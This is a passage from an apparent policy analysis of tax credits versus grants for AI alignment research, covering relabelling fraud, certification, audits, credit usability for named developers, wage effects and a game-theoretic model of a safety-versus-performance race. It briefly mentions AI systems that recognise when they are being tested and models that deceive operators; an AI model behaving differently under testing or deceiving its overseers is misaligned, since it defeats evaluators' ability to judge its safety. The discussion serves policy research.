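Companies already relabel spending to qualify for ordinary research incentives, where the definition is easier to apply than it would be for alignment research. Chen and colleagues (2021) used tax records to study a Chinese policy that cut the tax rate for firms whose reported research spending exceeded a certain share of sales. Reported research spending rose, but part of the increase came from firms relabelling other expenses as research. A threshold like this encourages relabelling because a firm just below it can gain a lot by relabelling a small amount of spending.

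HMRC, the UK tax authority, checks random samples of claims for research tax relief, so it has unusually good evidence on how often they are wrong. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) estimates that error and fraud cost £475 million in 2025–26, or 5.3% of spending on these reliefs. The rate was 11% in the schemes for smaller companies and 1.3% for claims by large businesses.

These are projections from claims made in 2023–24. HMRC checked 334 of those claims by small and medium-sized businesses and found at least some ineligible spending in 109. Its overall estimate for that year is 6.4%, with a range of 3.8% to 11.1%.

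The numbers were worse before the UK tightened its rules and hired more inspectors. In an earlier random sample, inspectors completely rejected almost one in three claims because no qualifying research had taken place, according to *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. Errors were slightly more common when a specialist adviser had helped. Most of the companies were probably mistaken or badly advised, since the first random checks found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of claims.

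Officials can also badly underestimate fraud and error until they start checking at random. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) reports that the UK estimate for 2020–21 rose from £338 million to £1.13 billion after random checks.

The 1.3% rate for large businesses mainly reflects whether their spending was on research at all, a test that capability research passes easily. The rate therefore offers limited reassurance about an alignment credit, even though the biggest claims would come from large AI developers. Inspectors would have to distinguish alignment research from capability research, when both are real research with qualified staff and proper laboratory records.

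Even a low error rate could be expensive, because capability budgets are so much larger than alignment budgets. The company in the earlier example spends $950 million on capability research and $50 million on alignment research. If just 1.3% of its capability spending were misclassified as alignment research, its reported alignment spending would rise by about $12 million, or a quarter. A government that looked only at tax returns might mistake that increase for new alignment research prompted by the credit.

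### Is relabelling irrational?

Arbel thinks it would be irrational for AI companies to scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research, and that doing so could damage their reputations.

The difficulty of hiding fraud is a fairly good answer to the worry that companies will redirect alignment research. Suppose a company claims a tax credit for a $10 million alignment project but secretly puts the team on capability work. It would have to invent records of experiments that never happened and rely on its staff to keep quiet, when it could pay for more capability research openly.

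Renaming existing research as alignment research is much easier than changing the research itself, since the company only has to edit its tax return. Even a subsidy that is modest compared with the company's budget gives it a reason to do this, if the subsidy outweighs the paperwork and the risk of getting caught.

In the earlier example, a company relabels $100 million of capability research and receives a $25 million credit. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that gets caught must repay the $25 million and pay a 20% penalty of $5 million. Ignoring the cost of paperwork:

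expected gain = $25 million − (chance of getting caught × $30 million)

With a penalty of 20% of the credit, relabelling pays on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 83%. If the penalty were as large as the credit, the threshold would be 50%. Damage to the company's reputation could matter more than either penalty. If getting caught also cost the company $50 million in lost business, on top of the 20% penalty, the threshold would fall to about 31%.

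But customers can punish a company for a false claim only if they find out about it, and tax returns are normally confidential. A government could strengthen Arbel's argument by publishing each project's name, the amount claimed and the result of any audit. Even then, concern for reputation would do little to discourage borderline claims. Many experts describe RLHF as alignment research, so a company that does the same would be unlikely to cause a scandal by losing a dispute with the tax authority.

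Arbel accepts that the line is hard to draw and says the companion article with Eyal-Cohen includes ways to attest and audit claims. A summary of the earlier draft, Arbel (2025), in *TAX LEVERS FOR A SAFER AI FUTURE*, suggests that the IRS use its experience of evaluating research, require detailed safety documents, and rely on industry benchmarks as they emerge. Requiring the documents would make relabelling capability research as alignment research more laborious. But the IRS's experience is mostly in deciding whether something is research, and relying on benchmarks would bring back the problem that Ren and colleagues found.

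Arbel also proposes a public safety leaderboard, arguing that companies can't reliably fake the technical achievement needed to top it. Whether that is true depends on how the leaderboard is scored. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Yet all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

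### What the safeguards can check

A government could restrict the credit to certain topics, have a technical agency approve projects beforehand, make companies publish their results, or audit claims afterwards. Each of these gives officials different information:

| Safeguard | What it can verify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of topics | The company's description matches an eligible topic | Work that mainly improves capability |
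| Advance certification | Specialists think the plan is for alignment research | A change of direction after approval |
| Publication | The team produced something that others can examine | How much the work cost, and any results the company left out |
| Audit | The company spent the money on the work in its records | Borderline work, unless the auditors have technical help |

The list of qualifying topics is the cheapest safeguard and the weakest. A narrower list would help, because "methods for detecting when a model deceives its operators" is harder to stretch to cover capability research than "alignment" is. But a narrower list would also exclude good ideas that nobody had thought of when Congress wrote the law, and one advantage of a tax credit is that companies can pursue such ideas without asking permission.

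Publication lets independent researchers challenge a dubious claim, particularly if the company has to report the effects on capability as well as safety. But outsiders can be too trusting. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", where people treat work as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. The same problem would affect a tax credit for the salaries of a company's alignment team. An auditor could easily check who was on the team, but the company could move capability researchers into it.

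Audits are slow and expensive. Britain increased the number of staff checking research claims from 100 to 500 after 2020, according to TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?*. Tribunals have since found that officials wrongly rejected several claims. In another case, a small company kept more than £335,000 of ineligible credits because the tax authority missed a two-year deadline.

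The full results of checks on 2025–26 claims will probably not appear until the 2028–29 accounts, by which time AI developers would have released several generations of models. Still, audits and better information seem to help. The overall UK rate of error and fraud fell from 9.9% in 2022–23 to a projected 5.3% in the latest figures. HMRC partly credits a form that requires companies to describe their projects when they claim.

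### Certification means official judgement

Advance certification is the most direct way to tell alignment research from capability research. It resembles the FDA's role in the orphan drug credit, but the FDA can use patient numbers, while an AI agency would have to read a research plan and decide whether it was mainly about alignment.

The agency couldn't wait for proof that the research had made a system safer, because that is hard to establish even after a project is finished. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what a system can't be made to do. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still be dangerous because of the other 0.1%.

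So the agency would have to ask much the same questions as a grant reviewer: whether the problem matters for alignment, whether the method could help to solve it, and whether the company would mainly use the results to sell a better product. The agency would probably need the same scarce specialists, including people with ties to AI companies, and they would make some of the same errors. A tax credit was supposed to avoid having officials judge individual projects, but certification would require them to.

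A tax incentive would require less judgement than a grant, because the agency would only have to decide whether a project qualified, without ranking it against hundreds of others or deciding whether it was worth the money. The company would still pay most of the cost, so it would have a reason to avoid projects it thought were useless.

The certifying agency would have to be very accurate, because there is so much capability research to keep out. Suppose the company with the $950 million capability budget and the $50 million alignment budget submits all of its research, and the agency approves 90% of the alignment research and 5% of the capability research, by value. The agency would certify $45 million of alignment research and $47.5 million of capability research. In practice, the company wouldn't submit work that was obviously about capability. But it could rewrite the descriptions of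 its borderline projects, which the agency is most likely to misjudge.

Certification would also slow companies down. They could start work before getting a decision, but the credit would then have less effect on their choices because they wouldn't know whether they would receive it. A compromise would be to certify only large projects and check a random sample of the rest, with technical experts helping the auditors.

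### Do grants avoid the problem?

Grant-makers can judge each proposal individually, so they don't need a legal definition of alignment research that works for every company. They can ask the team how it expects the work to affect capabilities, and reject the proposal if the answer is worrying. They can also fund a university that has no billion-dollar capability budget to relabel as alignment research. A grant programme's fixed budget limits how much its mistakes can cost, while an uncapped tax credit costs more whenever companies classify more of their research as alignment.

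Applicants still have a reason to exaggerate. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers can describe capability work in terms of safety to attract funders.

Careful reviewers can't prevent every gain in capability, even when applicants are honest. In 2017, a proposal to train AI systems on human preferences would have looked like a strong candidate for an alignment grant. Reviewers could hardly have known that the method would help create a huge market for chatbots. Funders also usually want results published, which makes them available to capability teams.

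Alignment research can also make AI more useful to people with bad intentions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in detail may reduce the risk that it acts against its operators but increase the risk that malicious operators use it to cause a catastrophe. It recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method could increase dangerous misuse. A funder could ask for this assessment in the proposal and again before publication, when the team knows more about its findings.

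A project that makes models slightly more capable but much less likely to deceive people may still be well worth funding. Grant reviewers can weigh those effects against each other for each project, whereas the rules for a tax credit have to classify the spending as alignment or capability research, or use a formula to divide it between the two.

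## Who receives the subsidy and what it buys

Suppose Congress found a good definition of alignment research and offered a 25% tax credit for it. Google could use the credit immediately, OpenAI might have to wait years, and a university would get nothing. Even when a company could use the credit, the money might go to higher salaries or more capability research.

### Which developers make a profit

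Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026) gives an operating margin of 31.8% on revenue of $127.6 billion, which is an operating profit of about $40.6 billion. Net profit fell by a quarter from a year earlier, largely because Alphabet's investment in SpaceX lost value, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. That loss in value probably has little effect on Alphabet's tax bill, since companies normally count gains and losses on shares for tax only when they sell them.

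Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. According to Kommersant's *WSJ*, this figure excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its executives and other staff in shares, so the full loss was larger.

Anthropic is harder to classify. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The recorded cost of the notes rises with Anthropic's valuation, although no cash leaves the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers Anthropic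 profitable for the purposes that matter most, and notes its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

Taxable income determines whether a company can use a credit, and none of these figures measures it. Past losses also matter, because US companies can carry them forward to cancel up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists operating losses that total about $12.9 billion since the start of 2023 when the third quarter of 2026 is added. If Anthropic's losses for tax purposes were the same size, it could earn about $16 billion before paying the full rate. Until then it would still owe tax on a fifth of its income, so it could use some credits.

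OpenAI is probably still far from profitable. It had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to leaked accounts described in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### What a $10 million credit is worth

A company that owes no tax can keep an unused US research credit for up to 20 years. The credit doesn't earn interest, so it loses value while the company waits. At a 10% discount rate, a $10 million credit is worth $8.3 million today if the company can use it in two years and $5.6 million if it has to wait six.

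Haykel suggests giving loss-making developers a refundable credit or a transferable one that they can sell, either of which would avoid the wait. The table uses three illustrative guesses: Anthropic could use the credit in two years, OpenAI could use it in six, and buyers pay 95 cents per dollar of credit.

| Who earns the $10 million credit | Ordinary | Refundable | Transferable |
|---|---|---|---|
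| Google | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Anthropic | $8.3 million | $10 million | $9.5 million |
| OpenAI | $5.6 million | $10 million | $9.5 million |
| A university or nonprofit | nothing | $10 million, if the law lets it claim | $9.5 million, if the law lets it sell |

On these assumptions, an ordinary 25% credit would be worth 25% to Google, about 21% to Anthropic and about 14% to OpenAI. The incentive would be weakest for OpenAI, which has the largest losses, even if its alignment research were just as useful.

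Refunds are better value for the government than transfers. The credit costs $10 million either way, but when a developer sells it, $500,000 goes to the buyer, who has done no alignment research. However, a company with no real business could file a false claim for a refund and receive cash, while it would gain nothing from an ordinary credit.

A company that makes a loss can still have plenty of money. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to The Tech Portal. A refund would make alignment research cheaper for Anthropic, which could already afford it, but would matter much more to a start-up with six months of savings. Young companies with less than $5 million in annual receipts can already use up to $500,000 of their US research credit each year against payroll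 taxes, which they owe even when they make a loss.

### Universities and nonprofits

A refundable credit reaches universities and nonprofits only if the law explicitly includes organisations that don't pay income tax. Congress did this for several clean-energy credits in 2022.

Such a credit could add a dollar of research for every dollar of public money, as long as donors didn't give less in response. Suppose an alignment nonprofit receives $3 million a year in donations and spends everything it raises. With a 25% refundable credit, it could spend $4 million, of which the government would pay $1 million. The nonprofit might need a loan, since it would have to spend the money before claiming the credit.

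But the nonprofit has to find the other $3 million first. A mathematician with a good idea and no donors gets nothing from a 25% subsidy. A grant is much more useful to people like that, because it can cover the full cost.

A company could instead pay a university to do the research and claim the credit itself. If only 65% of the payment counted, as under the existing research credit, a 25% credit would be worth 16.25% of the cost. The company would also choose the topic, so this route is unlikely to fund work that no company wants.

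### Higher pay for the same researchers

Austan Goolsbee's 1998 argument that federal research money mostly raised scientists' pay depends on how quickly the supply of researchers can grow. If a lab has to offer more to hire another researcher, it will usually have to raise pay for its current staff too, or they may leave. Much of a subsidy can then go to current staff for work they were already doing.

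A simple formula shows how much. If a 1% rise in pay attracts *e*% more research work, then the share of any small increase in spending that goes to higher pay is 1 / (1 + *e*). For a 10% increase in spending:

| Extra work when pay rises by 1% | Share of extra spending that goes to pay | Extra research |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | none |
| 0.5% | 67% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 25% | 7.4% |

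Nobody has measured *e* for alignment researchers. It is probably low for experienced ones, since a higher salary in 2026 can't produce someone with ten years' experience in 2027. It should be higher for people who could switch from other fields. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many researchers would do alignment work for academic pay if somebody funded them.

Goolsbee's argument concerned nationwide federal research spending, which was large enough to affect pay in many fields. A credit for alignment alone would be small compared with the market for AI researchers. If an engineer can do either alignment or capabilities work, her pay depends mostly on what capabilities teams will offer, and an alignment subsidy won't change those offers much. It may just persuade her to move to an alignment team. A general research credit is more likely to raise pay as Goolsbee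 described, because every AI company would be bidding for the same people.

Public grants are very small compared with what companies spend on pay. The Alignment Project's £27 million would cover about 30 hours of OpenAI's share awards to staff at the third-quarter rate. Those awards went to staff of all kinds, so the comparison doesn't show what an alignment researcher earns. But a public fund clearly can't outbid leading labs for their senior staff, and shouldn't try to.

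A subsidy can pay to train new researchers instead of moving existing ones from one employer to another. Training fellowships typically give newcomers a stipend and a mentor for several months. But mentors are scarce too, and if each can take only three fellows, doubling the number of stipends won't double the number of fellows.

AI systems now do part of the research, which could weaken Goolsbee's argument. If one person can supervise ten experiments run by AI agents instead of doing one by hand, a lab can expand its research without hiring proportionally more people. But someone still has to judge whether the results are meaningful. If a shortage of good judgement becomes the main limit on research, the few people who have it could become even more expensive to hire.

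### If computing becomes the main cost

Anthropic says it devoted 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The share was 12% for research driven by AI systems. This suggests that safety teams relied on automated research more than other teams did, although one week is a small sample and Anthropic decided what counted as safety.

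A subsidy for alignment should buy more research if computing replaces salaries as the main cost, because alignment teams buy too little computing to affect its price. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Another $10 million of alignment experiments would not change the price of chips, whereas a $10 million recruitment drive could noticeably raise pay in a small field.

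A subsidy for all AI research, however, could lead every developer to try to buy more computing at once. Chip factories take years to build, so prices would rise and chip makers would collect much of the subsidy, as scientists do in Goolsbee's argument.

A company may also be short of computing when it isn't short of money. Anthropic has to pay for much of its cloud capacity whether it uses it or not, so running an alignment experiment mainly means giving up what another team would have done with the machines. Suppose a company expects a $1 million block of computing to bring in $1.2 million if the alignment team uses it and $1.5 million if the capability team does. A 25% credit raises the value of the alignment work to $1.45 million, so the capability team still gets the machines. The credit would have to exceed 30% to change the decision.

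The rules on qualifying costs would also matter more, because the existing US credit favours developers that rent computers over those that own their data centres. Universities may have the researchers but lack the computers, so a grant that includes computing time could be more useful to them than one that pays only for staff.

### How a safety subsidy can fund capability research

A subsidy for alignment research can free money for capability research, even if the recipient spends every subsidised dollar as promised. Suppose the company in the earlier example has a fixed total budget, with $950 million for capability research and $50 million for alignment. Suppose also that the government introduces a 25% credit for alignment research and the company can use all of it.

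If the company keeps spending $50 million on alignment research, it receives $12.5 million, which lowers its net cost to $37.5 million. It can then spend the $12.5 million on capability research without cutting the alignment team's budget. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the claim, because the company did spend $50 million on alignment research.

How much money the credit frees depends on the responsiveness of alignment research to its cost:

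| Responsiveness | Alignment research | Credit | Company's own share of the cost | Freed for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 0.4 | $56.1 million | $14.0 million | $42.1 million | $7.9 million |
| 1 | $66.7 million | $16.7 million | $50 million | none |
| 2 | $88.9 million | $22.2 million | $66.7 million | −$16.7 million |

At a responsiveness of 1, the company spends the whole credit on alignment research. Above 1, it also moves money into alignment from other parts of its budget. At 0.4, which seems a reasonable guess for a large developer, the credit adds $6.1 million of alignment research and frees $7.9 million for other uses. If the company spends all of that $7.9 million on capability research, the credit adds more capability research than alignment research.

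This overstates the problem for a company with plenty of capital. If Anthropic already funds every capability project it thinks worthwhile, an extra $7.9 million may go unspent. That amount would also have covered only about four hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which totaled $8.9 billion. The main problem with substitution is probably that the public gets little alignment research for its money, not that the subsidy speeds up AI development.

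Grants to companies have the same weakness. If a developer would have paid for a $10 million project itself, a grant that covers the cost frees the full $10 million, which the developer can then spend on capability work. A grant to a university avoids this problem because the university has no comparable capability budget.

### A model of the race

Subsidies could also change how developers compete. Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modeled a race between developers to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely.

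For each developer:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, and a value of zero means it becomes no harder.

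A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so two equal developers each have a 50% chance. "Safety" is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance of not causing one. In the main version, either developer can cause a disaster. If neither does, the winner collects a prize worth 1. Otherwise, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Each developer chooses the spending that gives it the best expected result, given what its rival does.

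### Why cheaper computing can lower safety

More computing improves safety directly, but it also improves performance, which makes safety harder. Which effect is larger depends on θ. If a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance, its safety level is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both one half, and two developers each start with a 90% chance of causing no disaster. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If both double all their computing:

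| θ | Each developer's safety level | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises from 9 to 10.7 | 84% |
| 1 | stays at 9 | 81% |
| 1.5 | falls from 9 to 7.6 | 78% |

In the last row, the developers have twice as much computing and the world is more dangerous, but their chances of winning are still equal. They could avoid the extra danger by putting more of the new computing into safety, but a developer that did so alone would fall behind.

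Developers might not double both kinds of spending when the price fell, so Jensen and colleagues calculated how they would respond, and found the same dividing line. For identical developers, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, and raises it if θ is smaller. They couldn't prove this in general, but it held across the many combinations of numbers they tested.

Nobody knows the value of θ. Commercial experience with RLHF suggests that safety and performance sometimes improve together, which would make θ low, but it could be much higher for systems that can recognise when people are testing them.

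In other models, the effect depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical value. Above that value, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

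Tsoy's model of travel-agency chatbots, by contrast, found that competition usually made the agencies spend more on safety. The difference makes sense because the agencies' customers notice ordinary mistakes and can go elsewhere, while in a race the first developer to finish takes the prize.

### Which developer to subsidise

In the model, an enormous subsidy to one developer makes the outcome very safe. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also values reaching powerful AI sooner, it may keep pushing performance after its rivals have dropped out. The government would also have created a monopoly over a powerful technology, and the model leaves out the dangers of that.

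The effects of smaller subsidies are less predictable. Jensen and colleagues modelled halving the price of computing for one of two developers, one of which was twice as productive at improving performance. When safety gets moderately harder as performance improves, it is best to subsidise the stronger developer, which then moves further ahead and can be more careful. Subsidising the weaker one would make the race closer. When the difficulty rises faster still, subsidising neither is best. When it rises slowly and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one, because a developer that falls too far behind takes less care in order to catch up.

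Whether to subsidise the developer that cares most about safety depends on what caring means. If one developer thinks safety is difficult and its rival thinks it is trivially easy, subsidising the first is better when the gap between their beliefs is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. This rule does not hold if either developer can cause one.

When the developers agree on how difficult safety is but one thinks a disaster would be worse than the other does, it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer. That developer responds strongly to competitive pressure, so a lead lets it slow down and spend more on safety. The more worried developer stays fairly careful even when it is behind. If the subsidy goes to the more worried developer, its rival may spend less on safety to keep up.

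An ordinary tax credit would give the most help to developers that owed enough tax to use it. In 2026 that would favour Google over OpenAI, regardless of which was ahead or more careful. A modest alignment credit is unlikely to decide the race between developers, but a credit covering all AI research could matter more.

### Subsidising safety directly

Writing online as quevivasbien, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concluded that changing the price of computing didn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. A follow-up by quevivasbien, in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three alternatives:

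- a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research
- a subsidy on all of a developer's spending, if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold
- a penalty for developers whose plans miss the threshold

Certification, penalties and a safety-only subsidy generally work better than a plain computing subsidy. Certification and penalties can improve safety much more than the safety-only subsidy, and can cost much less.

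The safety-only subsidy most closely resembles an alignment tax credit. It probably has the same weakness as the budget example, where a developer could collect the money and do hardly any extra alignment research. Under certification, a developer receives no payment unless it reaches the threshold.

A developer might spend $1 billion on computing, including $10 million on safety, and have a 90% chance of causing no disaster. If the government wants 95%, the safety level must rise from 9 to 19. If α is one half and performance stays the same, the developer needs about 4.5 times as much computing for safety, which would cost an extra $35 million. A subsidy of 4% on all its spending would pay about $41 million, so qualifying is worthwhile. A 25% credit for safety alone would leave the developer to pay the remaining $26 million, which it may have no commercial reason to do.

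The threshold applies to how safe the developer will be after it receives the subsidy. A good reputation is therefore not enough to qualify, since a company might become less careful once it had more money.

Penalties can achieve the same thing without any payment. Imagine two developers who each choose to be careful or to rush, with these payoffs for one of them:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
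|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 4 |
| Rush | 12 | 6 |
| Rush and pay a penalty of 3 | 9 | 3 |

Without the penalty, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each gets 6. With the penalty, each always does better by being careful, so both are careful, each gets 10, and neither has to pay the penalty. A reward of 3 for being careful would change their choices in the same way, but the government would have to pay both developers.

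Developers might therefore welcome a penalty that also applies to their rivals. Anthropic's position on slowing down AI development is at least consistent with this. According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals do, but says the other measures need to apply across the industry.

The model assumes that an auditor can work out from a developer's spending plans how safe the result will be, which no real auditor can do. An auditor could check that a developer had set aside $45 million of computing for safety, but not that this had raised the chance of avoiding a disaster to 95%. If the certificate depended on spending alone, developers could qualify with whatever safety research was cheapest or most useful to their products. The advantage of certification over an ordinary alignment credit therefore depends on a safety test that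 developers can't easily game.

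## Grants and tax credits compared directly, and combinations of the two

A government that wants to subsidise alignment research has to decide how to split its support between grants and tax credits. Economists have compared the two for research in general, but not for alignment. OECD governments have moved towards tax relief, which by Van Reenen's figures made up 46% of their support for business research in 2016, up from 36% in 2006.

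### Better evidence doesn't mean a bigger benefit

Bloom and colleagues rate innovation policies on the quality of the evidence and on how conclusive it is. They rate tax credits "high" on both measures and grants "medium." They also place the main benefits of credits within three to four years and those of grants later. They call these ratings highly subjective.

Tax credits are easier to study than grants because researchers can compare similar companies on either side of an eligibility limit, as they did with the British tax relief. Grant funders pick the most promising applicants, who might have done well anyway, so the effect of a grant is harder to measure but not necessarily smaller.

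Suppose studies estimate that a tax credit yields $1.20 in benefits per public dollar, with a plausible range of $1.10 to $1.30, and that a grant yields $2, with a range of $0.50 to $3.50. The evidence for the credit is much stronger, but the grant still has the higher expected benefit.

The ratings also include a score for benefits minus costs, which Bloom and colleagues say combines the strength of the evidence with the average size of the effects. A well-studied policy could therefore outscore a more useful one that few people have studied.

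The better studies of grants give mixed results. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared academics who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with others who narrowly missed one. The winners produced about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%, perhaps because many of the others found funding elsewhere. Sabrina Howell made a similar comparison for US small-business research grants and found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital. Grants probably add most when the applicant has no other source of funding.

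### An extra 7.5 cents

Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, combined 251 estimates for tax credits with 347 for direct subsidies, meaning grants and cheap loans. After adjusting for publication bias (the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results), they found that both instruments led companies to spend more of their own money on research, and that neither did systematically better.

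Nine of the studies allowed a rough estimate in dollars. A 1% increase in public support raised companies' own research spending by about 0.015%, and support equaled about a fifth of that spending. An extra $1 of support therefore led to about 0.015 ÷ 0.2 = $0.075 of extra private research. Dimos and colleagues set out to measure private spending after subtracting the subsidy, so total research would rise by about $1.08. Most reviews of the US tax credit find a similar effect, one dollar of research per dollar of credit.

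The estimate for credits is uncertain because it comes from only three studies and is not statistically significant. The estimate for grants, from six studies, is more precise.

Credits that reward only increases in research did better than credits on all research, presumably because less of the money went to existing work. This strengthens the case for a credit with a fixed base. Direct subsidies also had a larger effect in more recent data, while credits did not. Dimos and colleagues suspect this is because agencies learn from dealing with applicants. If so, a new alignment fund might get better with practice, which is another reason to run it regularly.

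The evidence is mixed on whether tax credits work better for small companies or large ones. Dimos and colleagues found signs that they work slightly less well for small companies. But Rao and Simcoe (2026) see growing evidence that small companies respond more, even though large multinationals account for most of the cost.

### The cost of applying

*The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) describes a new study by Tuomas Takalo and colleagues that compares grants and tax credits in Finland. The study found that grants make society worse off because of the cost of applying, while tax credits make it better off because they reach more companies, although they cost the government more. An earlier study by Takalo and colleagues found that Finnish grants returned slightly more than they cost, so the result seems to depend on the method or the period.

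Applying to the UK's Alignment Project might have cost applicants about £1.6 million in total, or 6% of the £27 million that the fund awarded. That would be the cost if each of the 800 applicants spent three days on the first stage, each of the 101 shortlisted teams spent another 15 days, and a day of their time was worth £400.

The application burden is heavier for small grants, relative to their size. With about 13 applicants for each award, the first stage alone would use £16,000 of researchers' time per winner. That is almost a third of a £50,000 grant, but 1.6% of a £1 million grant. A funder could save some of this time by keeping the first stage short, as the Alignment Project did, or by making fewer, larger awards.

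### Which kind of research each one adds

Some research can benefit society much more per dollar than other research. Bloom and colleagues point out that tax credits are hard to aim at the research with the largest spillovers, while grant programmes can concentrate on basic research at universities. Dimos and colleagues similarly warn that a dollar of research funded by a grant might benefit society more than a dollar funded by a credit, but neither group measured the difference.

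It is unclear whether tax credits encourage cautious research, and the indirect evidence in Fornaro's review is mixed. Balsmeier and colleagues found that a Californian credit led to more patents, but mostly in areas that the companies already knew. Companies also made more use of patents that block competitors. But Melnik and Smyth found that US state credits made patents more novel and more valuable, without increasing their number.

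The evidence that public research has large spillovers is more consistent. Arnaud Dyevre used 70 years of company data and found that publicly funded research has much larger spillovers than private research. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens found that US government spending on non-defence research raises productivity, but only after more than eight years. They attribute this to the government's focus on basic research.

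Minniti and Venturini, however, found that tax credits raised productivity growth in US manufacturing while direct subsidies had no similar effect. This may be because grants work best when they pay for research that companies wouldn't otherwise do. A grant for research close to a company's own products may be no better than a credit.

In the three-project example, the comparison between grants and credits depends heavily on how well officials choose. The 25% credit cost the government $5 million, half of it wasted on project A, but it led to project B and left society $30 million better off, a gain of $6 per public dollar. A $10 million grant for project C gained $90 million, or $9 per public dollar. If officials sometimes mistake a worthless project for C, they have to be right 70% of the time for grants to match the credit.

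That figure falls quickly when companies have many projects like A. If they have four for every project like B, the credit costs $12.5 million for the same $30 million gain, which is $2.40 per public dollar. Officials then have to be right only 34% of the time.

### Companies that use both

Pless (2021), in *Are “Complementary Policies” Substitutes?*, studied UK companies that could get both grants and tax credits. A higher credit rate made grants considerably more effective for small companies, particularly those short of money, but less effective for larger companies. In a 2019 draft, Pless estimated that the higher rate halved a grant's effect on larger companies.

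In *Discussion of Jacquelyn Pless*, Stantcheva (2019) explains that combining grants with tax credits can help small companies overcome fixed costs, while large companies often collect the extra subsidy on projects they would have done anyway.

Suppose a start-up needs £500,000 for an alignment project, much of it for setting up a lab, and expects to earn £350,000 from the results. It can apply for a £100,000 grant and a 20% credit on whatever it spends of its own money:

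| | Cost to the start-up | Expected earnings | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant only | £400,000 | £350,000 | No |
| Credit only | £400,000 | £350,000 | No |
| Both | £320,000 | £350,000 | Yes |

A large developer that expects to earn £600,000 from the same project would go ahead without any help, so a second subsidy just costs the government more.

Evidence from other countries on combining grants and tax credits is mixed. *Estimating policy mix effects* (Nana Cheraa, Roper and Mole, 2023) cites one study that found the two reinforced each other in Norway, and another that found signs of the opposite in France. *Are Firms That Received R&D Subsidies More Innovative?* (Bérubé and Mohnen, 2009) found that Canadian plants with both kinds of support introduced more new products, including more that were new to the world, than similar plants with only tax credits. But officials may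 have given grants to plants with better ideas, which is difficult to adjust for.

Pless's findings suggest letting start-ups combine an alignment grant with a tax credit, but making large developers choose between them. The US research credit already excludes work that someone else funds, which prevents the most obvious double payment.

### Chip factories as a test

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 used both grants and a tax credit to subsidise chip factories. The Commerce Department received $39 billion for grants and loans to factories that it selected, and any company that built a qualifying factory could claim a tax credit for 25% of its investment, with no overall cap. The Act also authorised more research funding, separately from these two programmes.

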